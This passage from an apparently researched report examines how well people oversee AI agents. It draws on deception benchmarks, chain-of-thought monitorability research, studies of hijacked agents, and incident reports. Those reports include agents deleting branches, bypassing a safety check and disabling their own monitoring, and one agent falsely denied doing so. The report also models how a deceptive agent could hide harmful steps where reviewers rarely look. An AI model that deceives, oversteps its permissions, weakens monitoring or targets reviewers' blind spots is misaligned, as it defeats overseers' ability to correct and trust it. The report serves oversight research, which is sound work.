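In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4. They wrote two versions of 1,532 tasks. The neutral version contained routine requirements, and the other added an inducement to deceive, which could be a threatened penalty, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between goals. The neutral averages below come from the paper's figures for each model.

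| Kind of task | Deceptive, neutral version | Deceptive, with an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% (2–24%) | 51% (27–81%) |
| Writing and testing code | 10% (2–22%) | 37% (11–68%) |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 31% (2–58%) | 87% (48–100%) |

The tool tasks are the most similar to those in the 2025 study, but the neutral rates are much lower. Newer models may well be more honest about failed tools, but this comparison can't measure by how much, because Guo and colleagues made every task impossible to complete properly, while Xu and colleagues introduced tool failures in only some of theirs.

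A low deception rate under neutral conditions did little to predict how a model would behave with an inducement. On long tasks, Grok 4.5's deception rate rose from 3 per cent without an inducement to nearly 100 per cent with one. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate on long tasks both with and without an inducement, but it still deceived in almost half of those with one. An organisation that tests its agents only on routine work could therefore overestimate how honest their reports will be when a deadline or a performance target is at stake.

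Rewards had the strongest effect on eight of the nine models in the tool tasks. Adding more inducements to a reward lowered Claude Opus 5's rate of deception from 59 to 19 per cent, as it refused more tasks outright. Xu and colleagues think the combined inducements made the attempt to corrupt the model more obvious. If so, ordinary commercial incentives may lead a model to deceive more often than blatant encouragement to lie.

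Weak checking also increased deception in every model in the tool tasks. If people obviously neglect an approval step, agents might therefore report less honestly, and reviewers might also catch fewer of the dishonest reports. But the task materials in these tests described the gap in checking, and an agent in ordinary use may have no way to know that its reviewer skims.

The model that judged these tasks, Claude Fable 5, agreed with human annotators in 97 per cent of a sample of 100, far more often than the claim checker in the coding study did. Its task was easier because the test designers had supplied the facts, so it didn't have to work them out from a raw log. It was also a much stronger model than the claim checker.

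### How much of the reasoning a reviewer can read

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act, and this text may give reviewers another source of information. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that monitoring it could detect misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published earlier in 2025, warned that this advantage could be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

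OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) provided some reassuring evidence that models had difficulty shaping their written reasoning as instructed. Later results are less encouraging. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in model design improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they do write. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more capable.

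The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found similar changes in its tests of models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

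The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports one of AISI's measurements in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Someone who reads such a model's written reasoning may therefore see only part of the reasoning behind its plan. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that requires long reasoning.

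Most reviewers see even less than the model writes. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI systems in use, OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text. Anthropic's products could show the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and the settings. Only 11.5 per cent of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters. Written reasoning may be useful to a developer's monitoring software, but the users in these sessions had almost none to read.

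### The record the agent doesn't write

The log of tool calls is better evidence than any of these accounts. In one task that Guo and colleagues describe, an agent searched for the dose of a drug and found none, as its log showed. It then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Anyone reading the log could have seen that the dose was a guess.

An agent's log lists every tool call in order, with the exact command or file. Pilots have seldom had such a complete record. An agent can therefore be easier to follow than an autopilot if the reviewer sees the log, but harder if they see only the agent's report.

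The log has weaknesses too. At ten seconds per action, 59 actions would take about ten minutes to read, and some sessions are far longer. A command can start a script whose effects don't appear in the log. The log also doesn't record the agent's reasons, and it is reliable only if the agent can't alter it.

Ordinary software can shorten the log without relying on the agent's account. It can list the files that changed, the people who received messages, and any test results reported without a test run. The ledger that helped reviewers in the invoice experiment used records of this kind. For the charity's manager, such a list would include 60 detached tax receipts that match no step in the approved plan.

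## Experiments with deceptive or compromised agents

The comparison with cockpits and control rooms is weakest when an agent deceives its overseer. An autopilot with a faulty sensor fails the same way whether or not the pilot is looking, but a deceptive agent may put a harmful step where it expects little review, then describe the work so that nobody thinks to look there. *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about aviation, where safety design deals with random failures and human mistakes rather than deliberate attempts to subvert the system.

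"Deceptive agent" can mean three different things:

- A hijacked agent serves an outsider, who has tampered with something it reads or uses. The charity's agent might obey instructions hidden in a donor's email and send the mailing list to a stranger.
- An agent that hides its own failure is still working on the user's task but misreports how it went, for example by claiming a check it never ran.
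- An agent that pursues its own aim wants something its user doesn't want, and has a reason to get it past review.

Deceivers differ in how much control they have over where the harm appears. An agent hiding a failure can choose how to describe the failure but not where it occurred. An outsider can choose a target but often knows little about the particular reviewer. An agent with its own aim could choose the action, its timing and the explanation. If it has access to earlier sessions, it could also learn what the reviewer tends to skip.

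### Why an average catch rate overstates protection

Suppose the charity tests its manager by planting errors in the agent's proposals, in the same proportions as the agent's ordinary mistakes. The figures are invented.

| Where the error is | Share of ordinary errors | Share the manager catches |
|---|---|---|
| The stated steps of the plan | 50% | 90% |
| Names of files and recipients | 30% | 70% |
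| Side effects of a script | 20% | 10% |

The average catch rate is the sum of *w* × *c*, where *w* is the share of errors in each place and *c* is the catch rate there. This gives 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.02 = 0.68, or 68 per cent. A planner that knows the manager's habits would put every harmful step in a script, where the manager catches 10 per cent. If it did this only half the time and otherwise erred at random, the catch rate would still fall to 39 per cent.

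The difference is even larger if a single catch would get the agent shut down. If each catch is independent, this manager would miss all of five ordinary errors about 0.3 per cent of the time, but all of five harmful steps hidden in scripts 59 per cent of the time.

Timing can matter as much as location. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so an agent could gain by waiting.

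Reading the plan more carefully wouldn't help the charity catch harmful scripts. If the manager caught every error in the stated steps, the average catch rate would rise to 73 per cent, but the rate for scripts would still be 10 per cent. Unpredictable inspections would help more. If an expert thoroughly examined one script in five, chosen at random, and caught 90 per cent of the harmful ones, that rate would rise to 26 per cent. An organisation that plants test errors should measure the catch rate for each kind of error separately, and include kinds that its agents rarely make by accident.

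### Pilots who receive false signals

In the nearest older experiments, pilots in simulators were given false information. In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) had 22 pilots fly an approach to Munich that required a turn at a set distance from a radio beacon. For half of the pilots, the beacon falsely indicated that they had already passed it. Each pilot flew the approach twice, once with a warning from air traffic control of a possible cyber-attack on the aircraft and once without. The table shows how many turned at the right point.

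| | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| False beacon signal | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Normal beacon signal | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Pilots with the false signal made significantly more wrong decisions, although they averaged far more flying experience than the other group. Most of those who had no warning thought they had overshot the beacon and turned at once. They blamed the odd reading on an ordinary mistake of their own and did not consider an attack. A reviewer who sees something strange in an agent's work may also assume an ordinary mistake, since a misread instruction or a clumsy script is a much more familiar explanation than deception.

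The warning seems to have helped when there was an attack and done harm when there wasn't, although neither difference was statistically significant. It was deliberately vague and didn't name the system that might be affected. Telling reviewers that an agent "may be compromised" could likewise lead them to judge more sound proposals wrongly, and most proposals are sound.

This experiment doesn't test the out-of-the-loop problem, because the pilots flew by hand throughout. The false signal came from a ground station, and nothing in the cockpit was trying to get the pilot's approval. The setup is most like an honest agent whose tool returns false data.

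Smith and colleagues tested 30 Airbus pilots with three simulated attacks. In the subtlest attack, a false landing signal guided the aircraft towards the far end of the runway, along a path about 107 metres too high. All 30 pilots noticed. Four corrected their course and landed. The other 26 abandoned the approach at an average height of 930 feet, with little more than a minute left before touchdown. Many said everything had seemed fine until they could see the lights beside the runway, which show whether an aircraft is at the right angle.

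Those lights gave the pilots evidence that the attacker didn't control. Some pilots said that in fog they would have had much less to compare the signal with. The pilots also knew the study was about cyber-attacks, so pilots on an ordinary flight might take longer to notice an attack.

The other two attacks set off false alarms about nearby aircraft and approaching ground. By the end of the flight, 26 of the 30 pilots had turned the collision warning system down or off, and 12 had switched off the ground warning system. Most had recognised the alarms as false, but they had also lost protection against a real danger. An attacker could weaken an approval gate in the same way, by provoking so many pointless warnings that the user switches to automatic approval.

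### Normal readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is a closer match for a deceiving agent. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, worked out from Stuxnet's code what the plant's operators would have seen. An early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure in the centrifuges. The control-room screens and the automatic alarms would have received the recording.

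A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. It stopped the plant's own control program from updating its values, so any screen that took its data from the infected controller would have gone on showing the normal speed. Accounts of Stuxnet often say that it replayed recorded readings during this attack too, but Langner found that it didn't.

Langner also argues that the attackers avoided sudden mass destruction because it would have revealed the cause. They probably wanted the machines to wear out and break sooner. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* cites officials who put ordinary failures at up to 10 per cent of centrifuges a year. At that rate, a few more breakages would have looked like bad luck. Similarly, an agent's frequent innocent mistakes could hide a deliberate one.

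As with the runway lights, the best clue was outside the system under attack. Langner thinks staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. A second screen would not have helped if it drew on the same controller. Similarly, comparing the agent's report with the agent's own summary of the charity's database would not help.

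The resemblance is limited because outsiders prepared Stuxnet's deception in advance, and the software couldn't answer an engineer's questions or invent an explanation for an odd noise. Langner relied on the code and knowledge of the plant, without testimony from its operators, and says the actual effect is unclear. The case is therefore evidence of how one attacker can control both a process and people's view of it, but it can't be used to estimate how often people would catch such deception.

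### People working with hijacked agents

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested what people notice when an outsider has compromised their agent. The study used nine realistic tasks, including choosing a job applicant, booking travel, answering email and asking for advice on code. In every task, the agent had a hidden fault that an attacker could have caused. For example, the travel-booking agent overstated one company's price, and the email agent leaked private information. Each of the 303 participants did three tasks and said after each one whether they had noticed anything unusual, with "unsure" counted as noticing.

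Everyone received one of three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Attacks noticed | Attacks correctly described |
|---|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | Not stated |
| An alert that interrupted work when output looked suspicious | 25.0% | 17.2% |

The 8.6 per cent figure in the paper's summary applies only to participants who saw the notice at the start, though the summary presents it as covering all participants. The overall figure was 14.1 per cent. Both are probably shares of tasks, not of people, because the paper elsewhere reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28 per cent) noticed an attack.

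The group sizes are also unclear. The paper describes three nearly equal groups, assigned at random, but its results list 183, 60 and 60 people, and only those numbers produce the overall 14.1 per cent. If the groups weren't assigned as described, something other than the warnings may explain part of the difference between the groups.

#### Cheap checks

The interrupting alerts helped much more in some tasks than in others. Compared with the notice at the start, they raised the share of people who noticed the attack from 9.8 to 50 per cent for web searches and from 6.3 to 40 per cent for cover letters. The share rose only from 7.9 to 15 per cent for travel booking and from 9.3 to 15 per cent for email.

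Li and colleagues explain this result by the effort that checking takes. After an alert, a person can reread a letter in a minute but has to do research to find out whether a fare is right. The samples are small, since 60 people doing three of nine tasks each would leave only about 20 for each task with alerts, and the experiment didn't measure the effort of checking separately. But the explanation agrees with other results. The students in Manzey's study skipped the checks that required them to intervene in the system, and people judging factual answers did better when they had links to sources.

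A warning at an approval gate should therefore come with a quick way to check it. If the warning is only "This file may contain private data," the manager has to open the file and search it. If it also included the three columns that contain donors' giving histories, the manager could decide in seconds. A deceptive planner would have an incentive to put harm where checking is slow.

Alerts can also reassure people. Participants who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often reported more trust in AI afterwards, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. This is worrying because the alerts appeared when output looked suspicious, yet people reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks. A real system would also have to detect suspicious output before raising an alert, and a capable deceptive agent would try to prevent that.

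#### Experts and sceptics

With only the notice at the start, technical experts detected 6.8 per cent of attacks and everyone else detected 9.6 per cent. When a coding agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1 per cent of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's work but trust its process without checking it.

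These figures are too weak to support that claim. The percentages for the coding task match 0 of 22 experts and 3 of 37 others, a gap that could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that technical knowledge didn't protect people here, although better programmers caught more of the non-malicious defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. Knowing Python helps someone notice that a function ignores refunds, but it doesn't help them identify who published a package with a plausible name.

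People's confidence in their own ability to spot AI problems made no difference to how many attacks they noticed. Participants who reported little trust in the agent during a task noticed 23 per cent of attacks, compared with 7 per cent for those who reported more trust. Li and colleagues regard active scepticism as the best protection. But participants rated their trust after the task, so noticing something odd may instead have lowered their trust.

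#### Noticing and refusing

This experiment had no approval gate where participants had to accept or refuse an action. The tutorial also encouraged them to concentrate on the task, so people whose job was to review might notice more. But some of those who noticed something unusual might still have clicked "approve". Every task included an attack, so we don't know how often people would have reported a problem when there was none. If they did so in even 5 per cent of tasks without an attack, more than half of the 8.6 per cent could be false alarms.

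### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

An outsider can also mislead an agent without taking control of it. Many websites use dark patterns, designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. They had 22 people do half of the tasks on these sites themselves and oversee OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on the other half.

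The overseers watched recordings of the agent. They could pause a recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task. The paper reports that people avoided more of the patterns with oversight in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in 10, no change in 4 and worse results in 2.

The comparison also mixes the agent's skill with the overseer's. In earlier tests with nobody overseeing it, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other 5. Separating those two groups shows more clearly what the overseers contributed. The figures are simple averages of the paper's results for each pattern.

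| What Operator did in the earlier tests | People avoided the pattern when working alone | People avoided it when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the pattern (11 tasks) | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask (5 tasks) | 33% | 54% |

In the 11 tasks, the agent may account for most of the avoidance. The other five tasks are more like an approval gate, and people still fell for the pattern nearly half the time in those. Oversight raised avoidance from 33 to 80 per cent for ticked boxes and from 45 to 82 per cent for confusingly worded questions. It helped little with information buried in the page, which only a third of overseers handled properly. The individual percentages are rough because each condition had about ten people per task.

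People often avoided a trap without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This habit is sensible and would work against some deceptive agents too, but not against one that took care to look thorough. Every website in the experiment contained a dark pattern, so the results can't show how many harmless tasks such cautious overseers would have stopped.

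Oversight also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66 per cent of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59 per cent of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Layton's pilots were similarly less critical of a route once the computer had drawn it.

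The display added to the mental load by showing the agent's written plan on one side and the web page on the other. Eight people described switching back and forth and missing actions as a result. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. They would not have had to guess if the agent had explained its choices, but a deceptive agent could use its explanations to mislead them. Tang and colleagues suggest marking on the web page itself which parts the agent had read and which options it had considered.

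### What can be inferred about an agent with its own aim

Both experiments involve outsiders who mislead or take over an agent. Studies of people checking wrong answers and faulty code are relevant to agents that hide their own failures, because the reviewer sees work that looks finished but isn't. All of this research is less relevant to an agent that pursues its own aim.

People with the same evidence would probably do no better against such an agent than they did against Li and colleagues' attacks. Those attacks were fixed in advance and took no account of the user. A capable agent could do the same things and also adapt, by waiting until the reviewer was busy or by answering doubts convincingly. When an agent has been hijacked, software can also search for the attacker's instructions in the email or web page that carried them. An agent acting on its own aim may have received no suspicious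 input.

There are reasons to expect less than the worst case, though. An agent has to know a reviewer's blind spots to exploit them, and an organisation can limit what the agent learns by varying who reviews its work and what they inspect. The agent would also have to stay consistent over many tasks, and its developer can run thousands of tests on copies of it before release, so defenders have more chances to catch it than they would a one-off attack by an outsider. The reviewer is no more perceptive as a result, but needn't catch every attempt alone.

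Neither Li's experiment nor Tang's directly tested the earlier prediction that reviewers catch fewer hidden harmful steps than honest mistakes of similar seriousness, so the size of the effect remains unknown. A suitable experiment would show reviewers the same harmful action in two forms, once as an ordinary mistake and once as the work of a model that had seen their past decisions and was trying to get it approved. Half of the reviewers would also see a log that the model couldn't edit. Comparing the two forms would measure how much targeting lowers the catch rate, and comparing reviewers with and without the log would measure how much of that loss independent evidence can recover.

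## Accident reports, usage logs and interviews

Researchers can count the errors people miss in an experiment because they planted those errors. Nobody has that count for real work. Accident reports, usage logs and interviews can still show whether the mechanisms found in experiments also operate when mistakes can do serious harm and habits have months to form.

### Three accidents with older automation

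On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they hadn't trained to do. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

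France's air accident investigator, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that the crew never understood they were in a stall, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning then stopped because the measured airspeed had fallen so low that the computer treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

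The crew noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but they couldn't work out what the aircraft was doing. Most of the classic experiments study this takeover problem. Someone repairing an agent's work after a bad approval can usually stop the agent and spend an afternoon investigating, so the accident is a poor guide to how well they would do.

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 developed much more slowly. A morning thunderstorm disturbed the plant, and a valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. About five hours after the first disturbance, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, about one every 2.4 seconds. Their displays also gave them no overview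 of the process.

The refinery's operators had five hours, which should have been long enough to find a stuck valve, but they lost much of that advantage because the alarms drew their attention to one symptom after another. Unlike a refinery, which keeps running during an alarm, an agent normally pauses when it requests approval. The pause gives its reviewer time, but a stream of requests from other agents can use up that time.

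The third case involved a crew's consent to fire. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the aircraft hadn't answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms, and they lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

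A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. The task force also compared nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles with 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. A computer that misclassified only one in 10,000 of those flights would have produced about four false threats.

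The Tornado case is the closest of the three to an approval gate, because the machine supplied a conclusion and people decided whether to act on it with almost no independent evidence. However, the crew thought that refusing to act might get them killed within a minute. Refusing an agent's request usually loses only a few minutes of work, so a reviewer has much less reason to approve when in doubt.

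We can't use these accidents to estimate how often people fail. The BEA examined earlier flights on which airspeed readings had failed in cruise, and those crews kept control. Nobody has a full count of such recoveries, of alarm floods that ended without an accident, or of Patriot crews who correctly held their fire. The accidents are also famous partly because they illustrate these mechanisms clearly.

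### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its agents. In one logged case, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are versions of a project's code stored on a server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent tried to help but did more than the user intended.

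Examples that Anthropic adapted from the log show how this happens. One user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. Another agent tried to release software, failed a safety check and tried again with an option that skips the check.

Anthropic has also described three actions that its automated check blocked inside the company. One agent tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. A second tried to shut down processes on roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software, and had queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of chips. A third needed read-only access to billing records but chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

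OpenAI's cases from October 2026 are more worrying because the agents weakened the company's ability to watch them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two. In the first, a user told an agent not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history. The agent later treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair. In the second, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

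In both cases, the agent considered whether to keep the monitoring and decided that its instructions allowed it to weaken the monitoring. OpenAI thinks this may be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation. The company didn't consider these incidents its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Comparing the cases by what people had to do makes the differences clearer:

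| Case | Did a person have to approve the action? | What mainly went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | No, the crew had to take over | They lost track of the aircraft's state |
| Milford Haven | No, the operators had to find a fault | Alarms and poor displays hid the cause |
| Patriot and Tornado | Yes, within about a minute | The crew accepted a wrong identification |
| Anthropic's logged incidents | Not stated | The agent stretched an instruction |
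| Anthropic's blocked actions | No, software stopped them first | The agent chose a harmful way to reach its goal |
| OpenAI's alerts | No approval request reported | The agent stretched an instruction |
| OpenAI's removed monitoring | No approval request reported | The agent stretched an instruction, then denied it |

The agent incidents mostly began with unclear authorisation rather than with an overseer losing awareness. The person who said "cancel my job" may have known exactly which job they meant. The closest cockpit match is the type of conflict Olson and Sarter describe in which the automation does more than the pilot expects.

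An approval gate suits this problem because a question such as "Delete these 14 remote branches?" lets the user correct the agent before it acts. But someone has to decide which actions trigger the question. OpenAI's agents had already concluded that they had permission, so a gate triggered by the agent's own uncertainty would probably not have prompted the user. A fixed rule requiring approval for any change to monitoring would avoid that weakness, but the reviewer would still have to notice the change, which in a large software migration might be a few deleted lines among thousands.

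Awareness becomes a problem later, if a user believes an agent's denial and so keeps thinking that the monitoring works. The staff at Natanz would have believed their normal readings in the same way.

These incidents can't be used to estimate rates either, because companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic published its cases while promoting its automated check. There is some evidence that people who approve or refuse an agent's actions catch overreach, since Anthropic drew its test set of 52 overreaching actions partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. Nobody knows how many similar actions employees approved without anyone noticing.

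### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Usage logs record ordinary decisions as well as disasters. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts and said that so high a rate suggests many are clicking reflexively. They may well be, but the figure alone doesn't show it. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that people refuse, and *f* the share of harmless requests that they refuse. Then:

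refusal rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose that 2 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer, who refused every dangerous request and nothing else, would approve 99.8 per cent of requests. A reviewer who caught every dangerous request but also refused 2.8 per cent of harmless ones would approve about 97 per cent. So would a reviewer who caught no dangerous requests and refused 3.0 per cent of harmless ones. The approval rate is therefore almost useless for telling whether a reviewer catches dangerous requests.

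An earlier Anthropic article reported an approval rate of 93 per cent. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell from 7 to 3 per cent. People may have been paying less attention, but it is also possible that the agent had improved or the mix of users had changed. The test in which paid testers refused only 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention, because the experimenters knew which commands should have been refused.

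People's settings also suggest that they find the prompts a nuisance. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking. Anthropic adds that 5 per cent allow any command and another 43 per cent have rules that allow nearly as much, such as running any Python script. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about half of users or about a quarter have effectively removed the approval step for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether.

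Some of these users may be working in a sandbox, but others may have written a rule to stop one annoying prompt without realising how much it allows. A rule that permits any Python script also permits a script that deletes files, so someone could think they were still reviewing dangerous commands when most were running without review.

#### Why people refuse more plans

People reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for individual actions. This is good evidence that they don't approve everything they are shown. But users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design or want to add a requirement they forgot, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that plan approval is a much stronger safeguard.

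Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers a likely reason for the gap. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made roughly 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Users reviewing a plan therefore already have opinions about what it covers, whereas a permission prompt often concerns a command they left to the agent because they didn't want to think about it.

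This division of work probably helps people catch a wrong goal, in line with the first of the earlier predictions, but that isn't evidence that they notice technical flaws in a plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, most people trusted a currency plan that could never have worked. A fair comparison of plans and single actions would need errors of similar seriousness planted in both.

### From approving to interrupting

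Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users give agents full automatic approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt them more. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 per cent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop), compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users.

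Anthropic thinks experienced users have largely replaced approval of each action with active monitoring. The other reading is complacency.

The change is probably at least partly sensible. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who waited for it to finish could still respond quickly, and programmers can undo most changes to code. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, a model classified only 0.8 per cent of actions as irreversible. At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees may therefore have intervened less because the agent needed less help, not because they had become complacent.

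The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of close monitoring than it looks. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing a request, so they seldom need to interrupt. After switching to automatic approval, they have to interrupt to make the same correction. The interruption rate could therefore rise even if they noticed fewer problems.

Longer turns also give people more chances to interrupt. In Anthropic's later analysis, each prompt led to about 5 actions in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 where the user seemed to be an expert. If turns grew in the same way as people gained experience with Claude Code, a rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent of turns would be a slight fall per action, from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This is only an illustration, because knowing a task well isn't the same as having used the product for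 a long time. Published figures for interruptions per action would show whether the rate rose or fell.

People's reasons for interrupting also don't suggest that they are mainly watching for danger. In 32 per cent of interruptions, they supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, they had already received enough help. Stopping a harmful action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists, although some corrections may have prevented harm.

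Selection could also explain part of the trend. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its analysis on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the beginning than others to let the agent run.

Logs can't show which of the two readings is right without information on how often the agent fails and how serious its failures are. Giving up step-by-step approval seems reasonable for short, reversible coding tasks, but the case is weaker for longer work. By early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, well beyond Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching a quiet display.

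People were also less involved in complex tasks, where mistakes seem more likely. They had some involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The agent partly compensated by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this works only if the agent detects when it is uncertain.

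### More code than people can review

Programmers also usually review finished changes before adding them to a shared project. A proposed change is called a pull request, and asking a colleague to approve it is another approval gate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered staff to double output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

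AI accounts for only part of that increase. The researchers more cautiously estimate that using AI raised each developer's output by about half. But reviewers had to review all the extra code, whatever its cause, and there weren't enough of them. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
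| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with only a silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |

These percentages understate the change because the total was growing. If the 89 per cent applied in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved without comment about twice as many as before. This resembles the overload calculated earlier.

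A reviewer who approves a pull request without commenting may still have reviewed it carefully. They may have read every line and found nothing to add, or seen that the automated reviewer had already raised the important points. People also weren't simply approving whatever an agent wrote. When the researchers compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size, the AI-written ones received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging.

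The share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project within two weeks. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human review may never have prevented many reverts.

But a revert happens only when someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change. According to He, Agarwal and colleagues, reverts and quick fixes miss other defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. People who understand less of the code may also take longer to find its faults. The result is therefore better evidence that the company avoided immediate trouble than that its reviewers would have caught a rare, well-hidden danger.

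The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. Public projects show a similar reduction in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects run by 224 organisations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for those with signs of AI use was about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave more equal weight to each contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for much of it.

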